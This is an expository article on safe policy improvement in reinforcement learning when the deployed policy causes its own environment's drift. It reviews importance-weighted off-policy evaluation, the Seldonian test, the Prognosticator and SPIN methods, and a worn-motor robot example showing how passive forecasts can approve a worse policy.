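# Safe policy improvement when the deployed policy changes its environment

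## Safe policy improvement and the assumption of a fixed environment

Safe policy improvement is the problem of replacing a working decision rule with a better one while keeping the chance of a worse replacement below a stated limit. It is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. It matters most where a bad rule loses money or harms health, and researchers have developed methods with online advertising and insulin dosing in mind. The usual method is to test a new rule statistically on recorded data and deploy it only if the test gives high confidence that it would do no worse than the old one.

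The test assumes that the new rule will run in the same environment that produced the records. Often it doesn't, because tastes shift, hospitals change, and motors corrode. The system's own decisions also cause some of the change, as when a robot wears out its motors sooner by driving them hard. This kind of change is the hardest to account for in the test.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

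*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy example of a robot that does one task a day, either by walking or by running. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running finishes the task sooner and earns 10.

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary, which fits this robot easily. At each step the learner is in a *state* (for the robot, say, its position and battery charge) and takes an *action*. It receives a number, the *reward*, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends on the current state and action. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. This kind of environment, with its rules for next states and rewards, is called a Markov decision process. In the basic version these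 rules never change.

An *episode* is one complete run of interaction, here one day. The *performance* $J_i(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the environment as it stands in episode $i$. When an episode has many steps, researchers often multiply a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The robot chooses only once a day, so no discounting is needed, and a policy that runs with probability $p$ has performance $8(1-p) + 10p = 8 + 2p$. A robot that runs on one day in ten averages 8.2, and one that always runs averages 10.

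### Judging a policy from another policy's records

Testing a new insulin policy on patients could harm them if the policy is bad. Off-policy evaluation estimates a candidate policy's performance without deploying it, using data already collected by a different policy $b$.

The standard tool is the importance weight. For each recorded episode, take the probability of the recorded actions under the candidate and divide it by their probability under $b$:

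$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose $b$ runs on 10% of days and the candidate always runs. A recorded running day gets weight $1/0.1 = 10$, because running days are ten times rarer in the records than they would be under the candidate. A walking day gets weight 0, because the candidate would never have produced it. In 100 days with 10 running days, the weighted rewards add up to $10 \text{ days} \times 10 \text{ (weight)} \times 10 \text{ (reward)} = 1000$, or 10 a day, which is correct for a robot that always runs. The method also works for candidates that mix running and walking. For one that runs half the time, a running day gets weight 5 and a walking day gets weight 5/9, which gives the correct average of 9.

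Weighting the data works only if $b$ sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take, because no weight can supply evidence about an action that $b$ never took.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one dataset. Over 30 days $b$ should run about 3 times. If it ran 5 times, the estimate for the always-running candidate would be 16.7, and if it ran once, 3.3. In longer episodes the ratios multiply, so the error can grow. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured this effect on a simulated car that has to get up a hill in 20 steps, with rewards rescaled so that the true performance had to lie between 0 and 1. Among 100,000 recorded episodes the largest weighted reward was about 316, and the largest possible one was around 2.5 billion.

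A safety test needs a lower bound that the true performance exceeds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability that the user will accept. Classical bounds widen with the largest value a sample could take, so on the car data the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that cannot fall below 0. Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by capping every weighted reward at a threshold. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one. They chose the threshold on a twentieth of the data and computed the bound on the rest, which gave 0.154, compared with a sample average of 0.191.

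### The requirement

Write $\pi_0$ for the baseline policy, the existing one that its users trust, and $\hat\pi$ for whatever policy the procedure finally deploys. The requirement is

$$\Pr\big(J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_0)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

$J$ has no subscript because, in a fixed environment, performance is the same in every episode. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) added an episode subscript in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* and required the inequality to hold in a specified future episode.

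The probability is taken only over the data, because the true performance of a given policy is a fixed number. With $\delta = 0.05$, the requirement is that if one repeatedly collected the dataset and ran the procedure each time, at most 5% of the runs would return a policy worse than the baseline. This guarantee is a property of the procedure and doesn't certify any particular policy it returns.

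Definitions of safe policy improvement vary a little. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a fixed performance floor, which might be the baseline's known performance. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the new policy to perform slightly worse than the baseline, and evaluates it on a single true environment.

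A procedure that always keeps the baseline always meets the requirement but never improves on the baseline. Experiments therefore have to report both how often a method deploys a policy worse than the baseline and how often it deploys a better one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports both rates on synthetic data, and its method kept the rate of worse deployments at or below 0.05 across more than 2,000 repetitions.

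### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues generalised the requirement in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The user supplies a function $g$ that measures some undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are violations, and the algorithm must ensure $\Pr(g(\hat\pi) \le 0) \ge 1-\delta$. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Safe policy improvement is the special case $g(\pi) = J(\pi_0) - J(\pi)$.

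1. Split the recorded episodes into two parts. In their policy improvement paper of 2015, Thomas and colleagues put a fifth into the search part and kept four fifths for the test.
2. Search the first part for one candidate policy. A good search looks for high estimated performance and also predicts whether the candidate will pass the coming test, given how many episodes the test will have. A brilliant policy with enormous importance weights is a poor choice, since its lower bound will be hopeless.
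3. Test that single candidate on the second part. Compute a lower bound on its performance and compare it with the baseline. Where the baseline's performance is uncertain too, Chandak and colleagues compute an upper bound for it, allow each bound a failure probability of $\delta/2$, and require the candidate's lower bound to lie above the baseline's upper bound.
4. Deploy the candidate if it passes. If it fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in service.

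Step 1 splits the data so that the algorithm can test one candidate, once, on episodes that played no part in choosing it. This avoids two problems. First, if the algorithm tested two bad policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, each could pass by luck with probability up to $\delta$, so the chance of a mistake could reach $2\delta$. A real search goes through thousands of policies. Second, a candidate chosen for doing well on some data will look better on those data than it really is.

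A version of the problem returns when the whole procedure is repeated. Thomas and colleagues note in the 2019 work that the chance of at least one bad outcome can reach $k\delta$ after $k$ runs. At $\delta = 0.05$, this bound reaches 1 after twenty updates and no longer guarantees anything.

Their test case for policies was a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the insulin dose before a meal and an episode is one day. Here the Seldonian algorithm departed from the recipe above by testing every policy in a small set and choosing among those that passed. The comparison algorithm had a penalty for low blood sugar in its reward but no safety test, and it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. *Reinforcement Learning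 from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) has since used the same split, search and test to train language models.

### Where the fixed environment enters the proof

Importance weighting corrects for the difference in policy between past and future episodes, but not for any difference in environment. For a recorded episode $i$ with total reward $G_i$ and weight $w_i$, the expected value of $w_i G_i$ is $J_i(\pi)$, the candidate policy's performance in the environment *of that episode*. Averaging $w_i G_i$ over $n$ past episodes therefore estimates the mean of $J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi)$, but the user wants to know $J_{n+1}(\pi)$, the performance in the next episode. The fixed-environment assumption makes all of these values equal, so each past episode can be treated as a sample of the future.

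The assumption is easy to see in the 2015 lower bound. The theorem takes independent samples whose expected values are all no greater than some number $\mu$, and returns a lower bound on $\mu$. Thomas and colleagues then set $\mu$ equal to the candidate's performance. If the environment has been improving, past expected values lie below the future value, and the bound still holds but is looser than necessary. If the environment has been getting worse, past expected values lie above the future value, and the bound can exceed the true performance, which makes it unsafe. The independence condition also fails once Monday's actions alter Tuesday's environment, because Tuesday's record then depends on Monday's.

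Suppose the floor under the robot gets steadily more slippery, so that the reward for running falls from 10 to 7 over the recorded days while the reward for walking stays at 8. The weighted estimate for always running is about 8.5. With enough days, its lower bound exceeds 8, and the test replaces an always-walking baseline with a policy that will earn 7. If the same fall is spread over a longer record, the estimate stays at 8.5 and the lower bound moves closer to it, so the wrong decision becomes nearly certain, whatever $\delta$ the user chose.

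In a short section of their policy improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees "are only approximate" without stationarity, the technical term for a fixed environment. They note that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason. Chandak and colleagues describe the assumption as equivalent to plotting a policy's estimated performance in each past episode and fitting a horizontal line. Some recent work still makes this assumption. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) set a risk limit for a new policy by reweighting data from a safe policy. They reason that the shift in actions is the only difference between past and future, and add in a footnote that the environment must be stationary.

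### Passive, active and hybrid drift

To say how an environment changes, it helps to treat each episode as having an environment of its own. Call it $M_i$, and let $H_i$ be the full record of what happened in episode $i$: what the system observed, what it did and what reward it got. Chandak and colleagues, in the off-policy evaluation paper, describe the change from one episode to the next with a single rule:

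$$T(m, h, m') = \Pr(M_{i+1} = m' \mid M_i = m,\ H_i = h)$$

In words, $T$ gives the probability of each possible next environment, given the current environment and the interaction that took place in it. The environment is fixed when $M_{i+1}$ always equals $M_i$.

Drift is *passive* when the interaction makes no difference, so that $T(m,h,m')$ is the same for every $h$. It is *active* when the system's own earlier actions cause the change, and *hybrid* when both kinds occur together. Khetarpal and colleagues drew these distinctions in their 2020 review, where the dividing line is whether the size of the change is statistically independent of the actions. Motors show all three. They corrode with time whatever the robot does, they wear according to how hard the robot drives them, and in a real machine both happen. With invented numbers, the daily chance that a good motor turns into a worn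 one might look like this:

| Kind of drift | After a walking day | After a running day |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1% | 1% |
| Active | 0% | 10% |
| Hybrid | 1% | 11% |

The policy doesn't appear in $T$ directly. It comes in through $h$, because it determines which interactions are likely:

$$\Pr(M_{i+1} = m' \mid M_i = m,\ \pi) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid m, \pi)\, T(m,h,m')$$

Under passive drift, $T$ is the same for every $h$ and the probabilities of the interactions sum to 1, so the policy drops out of the equation. Under active or hybrid drift, the policy stays in. In the table, a policy that runs the motor on 10% of days wears it out at 1% a day in the active world, the same rate as in the passive world. If the policy always runs the motor, the active rate rises to 10%, while the passive rate stays at 1%.

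Mathematically, motor wear can be part of the state, which makes the environment fixed, and Khetarpal and colleagues prove a version of this. The robot's whole working life then becomes one episode, so a test that averages over episodes has a sample of one. Methods for single endless runs exist, but they rely on the system being able to return to any state, and Chandak and colleagues point out that a health service cannot revisit past years. Cutting the long run into episodes and linking them through $T$ keeps some repetition to learn from, but it requires an assumption about $T$.

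Researchers have mostly assumed that drift is passive. This is the easiest case, because no decision can alter how a policy's performance changes over time, and one can try to forecast it. Khetarpal and colleagues found that a clear majority of experiments on continual reinforcement learning used passive settings, although they judged hybrid drift the most representative of real applications.

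## 2017 to 2020: forecasting a policy's future performance

In the slippery floor example, averaging past results made running look better than walking. Extending a straight line through the daily estimates for running gives about 7 for tomorrow. Walking earns 8, so on that forecast the robot should keep walking. Between 2017 and 2020, overlapping groups of researchers, several of them at Adobe, developed this kind of forecasting into a method for evaluating policies, and later into methods for choosing policies and testing their safety.

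### Past estimates as a time series

The work began with online marketing, where a policy decides which promotions a website visitor sees. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) measured orders per visit in three years of data from one Adobe customer. Performance rose over the period, and the difference between the first 500 days and the next 500 was statistically significant ($p < 0.005$). They evaluated the same policy that had collected the data, so every importance weight was 1 and the weights couldn't have produced the trend.

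An average of past estimates lags behind a trend like this. New data move the average in the right direction, but it never catches up. Their remedy has three steps:

1. For each past episode $i$, compute the importance-weighted estimate $\hat J_i(\pi) = w_i G_i$ of how policy $\pi$ would have done in that episode.
2. Put the estimates in order of time.
3. Fit a forecasting model to the series and predict the next value.

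For step 3 they used ARIMA, a standard family of statistical models that predict the next value of a series from its recent values and recent forecasting errors. Any other forecasting model could be used instead.

Because importance-weighted estimates for single episodes are so noisy, the trend shows only over many of them.

Thomas and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car that has to get up a hill, and weakened its engine a little each episode, by about 31% over 20,000 episodes. The evaluated policy's performance fell from around −400 to around −650. The forecast had a typical error of 17.2, compared with 68.2 for the average. On marketing data from three large companies, the forecast's error was about half the average's where drift was strong (0.0033 against 0.0068 orders per visit), slightly lower where drift was mild, and the same where there was little drift.

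With real data nobody knows a policy's true performance, so they scored each prediction against the next noisy estimate. The noise inflates both methods' error, so their ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap between them. They offered no theory or confidence bound, so the forecast couldn't yet serve as a safety test.

Their definition of a changing environment allowed for active drift, and they gave the example of a car whose brake pads wear faster under a policy that brakes more. The method does not account for this, and in the simulation the engine weakened on a fixed schedule regardless of how the car was driven. The method therefore produces a *passive forecast*, which extends the past trend as if the choice of policy had no effect on it.

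### Choosing a policy by its forecast

The 2017 method evaluates a policy that someone has already proposed. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) uses the forecast to search for a policy. Its algorithm, Prognosticator, adjusts a policy's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the forecast.

They fit the trend by ordinary least squares, with the episode number as the only input. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the past estimates:

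$$\hat J_{n+1}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \zeta_i\, \hat J_i(\pi)$$

The weights $\zeta_i$ depend on the episode numbers and on the kind of curve, and the rewards don't enter into them. For a straight line through three episodes, the weights for predicting the fourth are −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Here is what they do to two invented policies:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Average | Forecast for episode 4 |
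|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | | |
| Policy A | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Policy B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Policy A did better in every past episode, but the forecast is higher for B because B is improving. The negative weight on early episodes means that a bad early result raises a policy's forecast. Any method that gives every past episode a positive weight would rank A above B here, whether it weights all episodes equally or gives recent ones more weight. The drawback of the negative weight is that an early estimate that is low by chance also raises the forecast.

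A straight line is too rigid for many trends, so in their experiments Chandak and colleagues fitted a sum of sine and cosine waves, known as a Fourier basis. If a new policy will run for $L$ episodes before the next update, Prognosticator maximises the average forecast over all $L$. It also gives policies a bonus for staying somewhat random, because the algorithm can't detect that an action has become worthwhile if the policy never tries it, and because near-certain choices lead to enormous importance weights later. Chandak and colleagues found that the algorithm was sensitive to the size of this bonus. A second version of the curve fit gives more influence to episodes with large importance weights, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

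The experiments compared Prognosticator with two methods that adapt only after a change has happened, one using just the newest data and the other using all past data equally. The three simulated test problems were a recommender system, a moving target that an agent must reach, and insulin dosing. On the recommender problem, all the methods did about equally well when the environment was fixed, but the other two methods quickly fell behind as drift sped up. On the insulin problem, where the importance weights were noisiest, the plain version of Prognosticator did no better than the method that used all past data, and only the version with the adjusted fit did well across all speeds. These were the best results from 2,000 settings per algorithm on each problem, which is more tuning than a hospital could do.

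Later work has been less favourable to Prognosticator. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) trained policies on a month of viewing records from the video app Kuaishou and evaluated them on the following month. Prognosticator's policy scored 1.39 (roughly, how much of each video people watched), below the 1.48 of a method that ignored drift. Their own method, which borrows from past days that resemble the target day, such as the same day of the week, scored 1.67. This ranking is weak evidence, because results varied a lot between the ten runs, with standard deviations around 0.6 for both Prognosticator and their method. Still, they give a plausible explanation for Prognosticator's lower score, which is that the episode number provides little information for predicting the future, and the estimates for each period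 get noisy when the data are cut into many periods. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes another practical limit, that Prognosticator needs to interact with the environment while it learns.

### Why a guarantee needs an assumption about change

Prognosticator deploys whatever policy has the best forecast, with no check on how uncertain that forecast is. SPIN, from the paper on safe policy improvement that Chandak and colleagues published in the same year, adds the check. It applies the requirement for safe policy improvement to a chosen future episode $n+L$:

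$$\Pr\big(J_{n+L}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{n+L}(\pi_0)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Without some limit on how the environment can change, no algorithm can guarantee safety and still deploy new policies. Running may have earned a reward of 10 on each of the past thousand days, but the floor could still turn to ice tomorrow. Past data therefore can't rule out any future performance between the worst and best possible outcomes, so researchers have to assume something about how the environment changes. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023), for instance, assumes that rewards jump at known times and stay fixed in between.

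The usual choice is a speed limit on the environment, called a Lipschitz condition. Suppose that from one episode to the next, the expected reward for any action changes by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and the probabilities of the possible next states change by at most $\varepsilon_P$ in total. Suppose also that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Chandak and colleagues prove that the performance of any policy then satisfies

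$$|J_n(\pi) - J_{n+L}(\pi)| \le L\left(\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R\right)$$

This bound is valid but nearly useless for a safety test, because $1-\gamma$ is usually small and the formula divides by its square. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and changes of only $\varepsilon_P = \varepsilon_R = 0.001$, the bracket equals 10. Performance lies between −100 and 100, so after 20 episodes the bound allows a policy to go from the best possible performance to the worst.

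A sharper proof wouldn't help much, because the formula is already close to what can happen. For example, a machine might earn 1 at every step and never fail, then acquire between two episodes a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of breaking for good, after which it loses 1 at every step. That is a change of $\varepsilon_P = 0.001$, and it lowers the machine's performance from 100 to about 90.6, a drop of about 9.4. The formula's limit is a drop of 9.9. Small changes in the rules can have large effects because they act at every step.

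SPIN therefore puts the assumption on performance itself. For every policy $\pi$, it assumes

$$J_i(\pi) = \phi(i)\,c_\pi + \text{noise}$$

where $\phi(i)$ is a fixed list of functions of the episode number, such as a constant and some sine and cosine waves, and $c_\pi$ says how much of each function goes into the trend for $\pi$. The noise averages zero and is independent from episode to episode. If $\phi$ contains only a constant, SPIN reduces to the older test for a fixed environment.

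This assumption is easier to work with, but it is hard to know when it holds. It rules out sudden jumps, such as a robot breaking a leg or getting new sensors. It also requires some lasting pattern, such as a repeating cycle, because the list of functions stays the same length as the records grow. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published Chandak and colleagues, had no good intuition for what the assumption meant for the underlying rewards and transitions, and another wondered how many real problems would meet it. In a blog post about the work, Chandak and colleagues list the first reviewer's concern as an open question. They suggest that users run standard goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the curve suits their data.

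### The safety test in SPIN

SPIN follows the Seldonian procedure, but its bounds apply to *forecast* performance. It searches for the policy with the highest lower bound. To pass the test, this candidate's lower bound must still exceed the baseline's upper bound, with each bound computed at $\delta/2$. The deployed policy runs for $L$ more episodes, SPIN adds the new data to the old, and the cycle repeats.

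The intervals come from a bootstrap, which generates many artificial versions of the past series and measures how much the forecast varies among them.

Forecasting makes the estimate of a policy's performance less precise, even when the environment is fixed and a simple average would be enough. With a straight-line trend and many episodes, the forecast of the next value has about twice the standard error of the average, so it needs about four times as much data to be equally precise. In a fixed environment, a candidate policy that would pass a safety test based on the average may therefore fail one based on the forecast.

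The guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests, because Chandak and colleagues prove only that the intervals reach the stated confidence as the number of episodes goes to infinity. With a finite record, the intervals are approximate. The proof assumes independent episodes, but SPIN uses earlier data to choose the policy that collects later data. SPIN also reuses old test data in later tests, which keeps the intervals narrow but adds a further error that its designers judged to be small. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the failure rate stays near $\delta$.

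### What happened at different speeds of drift

The main experiment used a simulated recommender system in which a user's interest in each product rises and falls with the seasons. The baseline recommended each product with a probability proportional to its initial reward, as an expert might when first setting up the system. Speed 0 meant no drift, and speeds 1 to 3 meant progressively faster cycles. The allowed failure rate was 5%. Chandak and colleagues averaged over 1,000 settings of each algorithm at each speed, with ten runs per setting, because someone applying the algorithm in practice wouldn't know the best setting.

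The table gives the results when SPIN and the fixed-environment test each used half of the data to search for a policy and half to test it. A violation means that the algorithm deployed a policy worse than the baseline.

| Method | Measure | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Violations | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| SPIN | Improvement on baseline | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
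| Fixed-environment test | Violations | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Fixed-environment test | Improvement on baseline | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Forecast with no safety test | Violations | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Forecast with no safety test | Improvement on baseline | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

SPIN's violation rate slightly exceeded its 5% target at speeds 2 and 3, partly because the data were finite and partly because the experimenters deliberately gave it trend models of different sizes, some of which couldn't match the true trend. Using three quarters of the data for the search lowered the violation rates at those speeds to 5.1% and 5.4%, but it also lowered the gains, because a smaller test set makes the test harder to pass.

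The results without a safety test are also relevant to Prognosticator. Whenever there was drift, forecasting alone led to violations in more than a third of cases, so the test provided most of the protection.

The fixed-environment test did worst at the slowest drift, where its violation rate was about four times the target. Faster drift makes the rewards swing more, which makes the estimates more variable and the confidence intervals wider. The candidate policy then seldom passes, and the algorithm keeps the baseline, which is safe by definition. Under slow drift, the estimates look steady and the intervals are narrow, so the test approves policies based on past data that no longer applies. The test's small gains at speeds 2 and 3 fit this explanation.

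Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones. This can't be true at every slow speed, since the same test had no violations at speed 0. The worst speed is somewhere between 0 and 3, but with only four speeds tested, nobody knows where. It probably depends on how much data the test has, since a longer record narrows the intervals.

### The simulated patient

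The second experiment used an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. An episode is again one day, simulated minute by minute, and the policy sets the insulin injection before a meal with a formula that doctors use:

$$\text{injection} = \frac{\text{current glucose} - \text{target glucose}}{CF} + \frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}$$

The learning system tunes $CF$ and $CR$, which depend on the patient's body. As an invented but realistic example, suppose glucose is 80 above target, $CF$ is 40, the meal has 60 grams of carbohydrate and $CR$ is 12. The dose is then $80/40 + 60/12 = 7$ units. If the patient later becomes more sensitive to insulin, the same dose can push glucose dangerously low.

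The experimenters created drift by moving the patient's insulin sensitivity, glucose absorption and other body parameters back and forth between two known configurations. The baseline was a pair of values that were nearly optimal for the first day, like a doctor's initial prescription.

This is a harder test of SPIN because its trend assumption is probably false here. Body parameters pass through a set of nonlinear equations before they affect performance, so nobody knows the exact shape of the trend. SPIN's failure rate still stayed near 5%, while the fixed-environment test's rate again exceeded 5% under drift. Average improvement was similar for both because the fixed-environment test sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but its bad deployments cancelled the gain.

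### Stated limits

Chandak and colleagues state that SPIN requires the drift to be passive and every policy's performance to change smoothly. They also warn that importance weights make the estimates noisy, that SPIN needs the recorded probabilities of past actions, and that simulated drift may not resemble real drift. The Prognosticator paper states the same two conditions on drift.

Every SPIN experiment met the first condition by design. The seasons in the recommender system changed regardless of what it recommended, and the patient's body parameters oscillated regardless of the dose the policy chose. The experiments therefore give no evidence about active drift, although the SPIN paper's examples of smooth change include a robot's motor friction and battery capacity, both of which depend on how hard the robot works.

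## Why the forecasts fail when the policy causes the change

SPIN predicts a new policy's performance from data collected under an older policy. This is sound if the environment would have changed in the same way under either policy. If the older policy's actions caused some of the change, the trend in the data includes the effects of those actions, and the new policy's actions will have different effects. The forecast then assumes that the environment will keep changing as it would under the older policy, and the safety test uses that forecast to decide whether to deploy the new one.

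### The response gap

Suppose policy $b$ has run for $n$ episodes and a user is thinking of replacing it with a candidate $\pi$. Two numbers matter for episode $n+L$:

- $J^{b}_{n+L}(\pi)$ is what $\pi$ would earn in that episode if $b$ stayed in service until then and $\pi$ took over for that one episode only.
- $J^{\pi}_{n+L}(\pi)$ is what $\pi$ would earn in that episode if it ran from episode $n+1$ onwards.

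The superscript is the policy that ran in the meantime, and the policy in brackets is the one that earns the reward. The *response gap* is the difference:

$$\Delta_L(\pi) = J^{\pi}_{n+L}(\pi) - J^{b}_{n+L}(\pi)$$

Under passive drift, the environment reaches the same condition whichever policy is deployed, so the gap is zero for every policy. Under active or hybrid drift, the gap can be large, and it can be positive or negative.

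A passive forecast estimates $J^{b}_{n+L}(\pi)$, but users want a guarantee about $J^{\pi}_{n+L}(\pi)$, the performance of $\pi$ in an environment shaped by its own actions. Importance weights estimate how $\pi$ would have performed in each past episode, given an environment that $b$'s actions had helped to produce. Extrapolating from these estimates therefore predicts how $\pi$ would perform if $b$ continued to shape the environment.

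In the simplest case the baseline policy collected the data, so $b$ is also the policy that the candidate has to beat. The candidate's true advantage then splits into two parts:

$$J^{\pi}_{n+L}(\pi) - J^{b}_{n+L}(b) = \big[J^{b}_{n+L}(\pi) - J^{b}_{n+L}(b)\big] + \Delta_L(\pi)$$

The safety test estimates only the part in square brackets, which compares the two policies in the environment that $b$ would leave behind.

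*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines a related measure, the "train-test-deploy gap", as the difference between a policy's performance on historical data and its performance once deployed. The response gap instead compares two futures, so it excludes drift that would happen under either policy.

### A robot that wears out its motor

In Chandak and colleagues' version of the walking and running robot, running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both gaits. A method built for passive drift would attribute the decline to outside causes. Since running earns more than walking on any given day, the method would choose running every day and make the damage worse.

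No rate of wear is given, so the numbers from here on are invented for illustration. The motor's condition starts at 1. Walking earns a daily reward of 8 times the condition, and running earns 10 times the condition. Each run multiplies the condition by $e^{-0.002}$, a loss of about 0.2%, and walking does no damage. The baseline $b$ chooses running on 10% of days, so after 1,000 days and about 100 runs, the motor's condition is about $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$.

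In the records, every policy's performance has fallen by the same proportion. Always running would have earned 10 on the first day and would earn 8.19 now, while the baseline's earnings have fallen from 8.2 to 6.71. Suppose the data are enough to recover these curves exactly, and the forecast extends them without error for another 500 days. The baseline would run about 50 more times, which brings the condition to $e^{-0.3} = 0.741$. The forecast is therefore 7.41 for always running and 6.07 for the baseline, so always running passes the test.

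A robot that really does run every day for 500 days brings the condition down to $e^{-1.2} = 0.301$ and earns 3.01.

| Policy | Passive forecast, 500 days ahead | True performance if deployed now | Response gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always walk | 5.93 | 6.55 | +0.62 |
| Baseline (runs on 10% of days) | 6.07 | 6.07 | 0 |
| Always run | 7.41 | 3.01 | −4.40 |

The switch looks good at first because always running earns 8.19 a day, compared with 6.71 for the baseline. Its daily reward falls below the baseline's after about 110 days, and its total reward since the switch falls below the baseline's after about 230 days.

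The forecast is exactly right for the baseline, because running the baseline caused the wear in the records and will go on causing wear at the same rate if it stays in service. Chandak and colleagues point out more generally that active and passive drift don't need to be separated when the policy being evaluated also collected the data. An operator can therefore use passive forecasts to predict how the current policy will do if it is kept, even when that policy is causing the drift.

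At any horizon, the passive forecast ranks policies that run with probability $p$ by $8+2p$, so more running always looks better. Beyond 125 days, the true ranking is the reverse, and always walking is best. Choosing the policy with the highest forecast therefore selects always running, which is also the policy that differs most from $b$ and has the largest response gap. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* similarly warns that stronger policies may cause larger shifts.

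### More data make the test more confidently wrong

As with the slippery floor, a longer record narrows the interval around the wrong value, which here is $J^{b}_{n+L}(\pi)$.

To see how fast the guarantee decays, suppose we compute a 95% lower bound on the candidate's performance, the errors are normally distributed, and the response gap starts equal to one standard error. Four times as much data halves the standard error, so the same gap equals two standard errors.

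| Amount of data | Gap in standard errors | Chance that the bound holds, harmful response | Chance that the bound holds, helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 74% | over 99% |
| 4× | 2 | 36% | over 99% |
| 16× | 4 | 1% | over 99% |

With no gap, the chance would be 95% in every row.

A false bound doesn't always lead to a bad decision. For performance 100 days ahead, the forecast for always running is 8.03 and the truth is 6.70, so a precise lower bound would be false. But the baseline would earn 6.58 on that day, so always running is still slightly better. The decision is wrong when the harm from the response exceeds the apparent advantage. At 500 days, the harm is 4.40 and the apparent advantage is 1.33, so with enough data the test approves the worse policy almost every time.

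When the environment's response is helpful, the test can make a different mistake and reject a better policy. In the table of policies, always walking has a forecast of 5.93, below the baseline's 6.07, so the test keeps the baseline. Always walking would have earned 6.55 because it spares the motor. The user misses an improvement but is no worse off than before, and the guarantee still holds. These protections depend on the baseline having collected the data, and they fail once another policy has been in service.

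### Going back to the baseline

Under active drift, a baseline reinstated after a candidate disappoints must operate in the environment the candidate changed. If the candidate runs for 500 days, the reinstated baseline earns $8.2 \times 0.301 = 2.47$ a day, compared with 6.07 if it had never left service. The loss is permanent because the motor does not recover.

Other environments are easier to restore. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) notes that an earlier framework made the environment depend only on the policy currently deployed. If that were true, reinstating the baseline would restore its old environment at once. The paper instead lets each environment depend partly on the one before it, as when the users of a recommender system or a chatbot adapt to a new policy. If that dependence is weak enough for old influences to fade, reinstating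 the baseline works after a delay. How much a rollback recovers therefore depends on the particular environment and has to be measured there. A safety test on past data doesn't measure it, because nobody has yet deployed the candidate and withdrawn it.

Testing again after the damage doesn't help either. Suppose the user notices the drop in reward and compares the two policies again on the worn motor. Always running still earns more than the baseline, 3.01 against 2.47. It earns 22% more in any condition of the motor, because wear lowers both rewards by the same proportion. Researchers later called such a policy performatively stable, meaning that it is the best choice in the environment its own deployment produces.

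*When Better Gets Worse* (2026) raises the same problem for AI agents that repeatedly replace themselves with improved versions. It argues that even a fixed external verifier can pick the wrong update when deployment changes the world in which that update is evaluated, and that an evaluation method can rank policies correctly and still lead to the wrong replacement. The robot's daily comparison is an example, since running is the better choice on each day taken alone.

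A new passive forecast makes matters worse. Suppose the deployed policy walks just often enough for importance weighting to work, and the user forecasts another 500 days from the 500 days of heavy running. The forecast extends the steep decline in those records to both policies, which gives 1.11 for always running and 0.91 for the baseline. The baseline would actually slow the wear and earn about 2.23, twice as much as running. Because the baseline is now the policy with a helpful response, the test underestimates it and approves the policy that is causing the wear.

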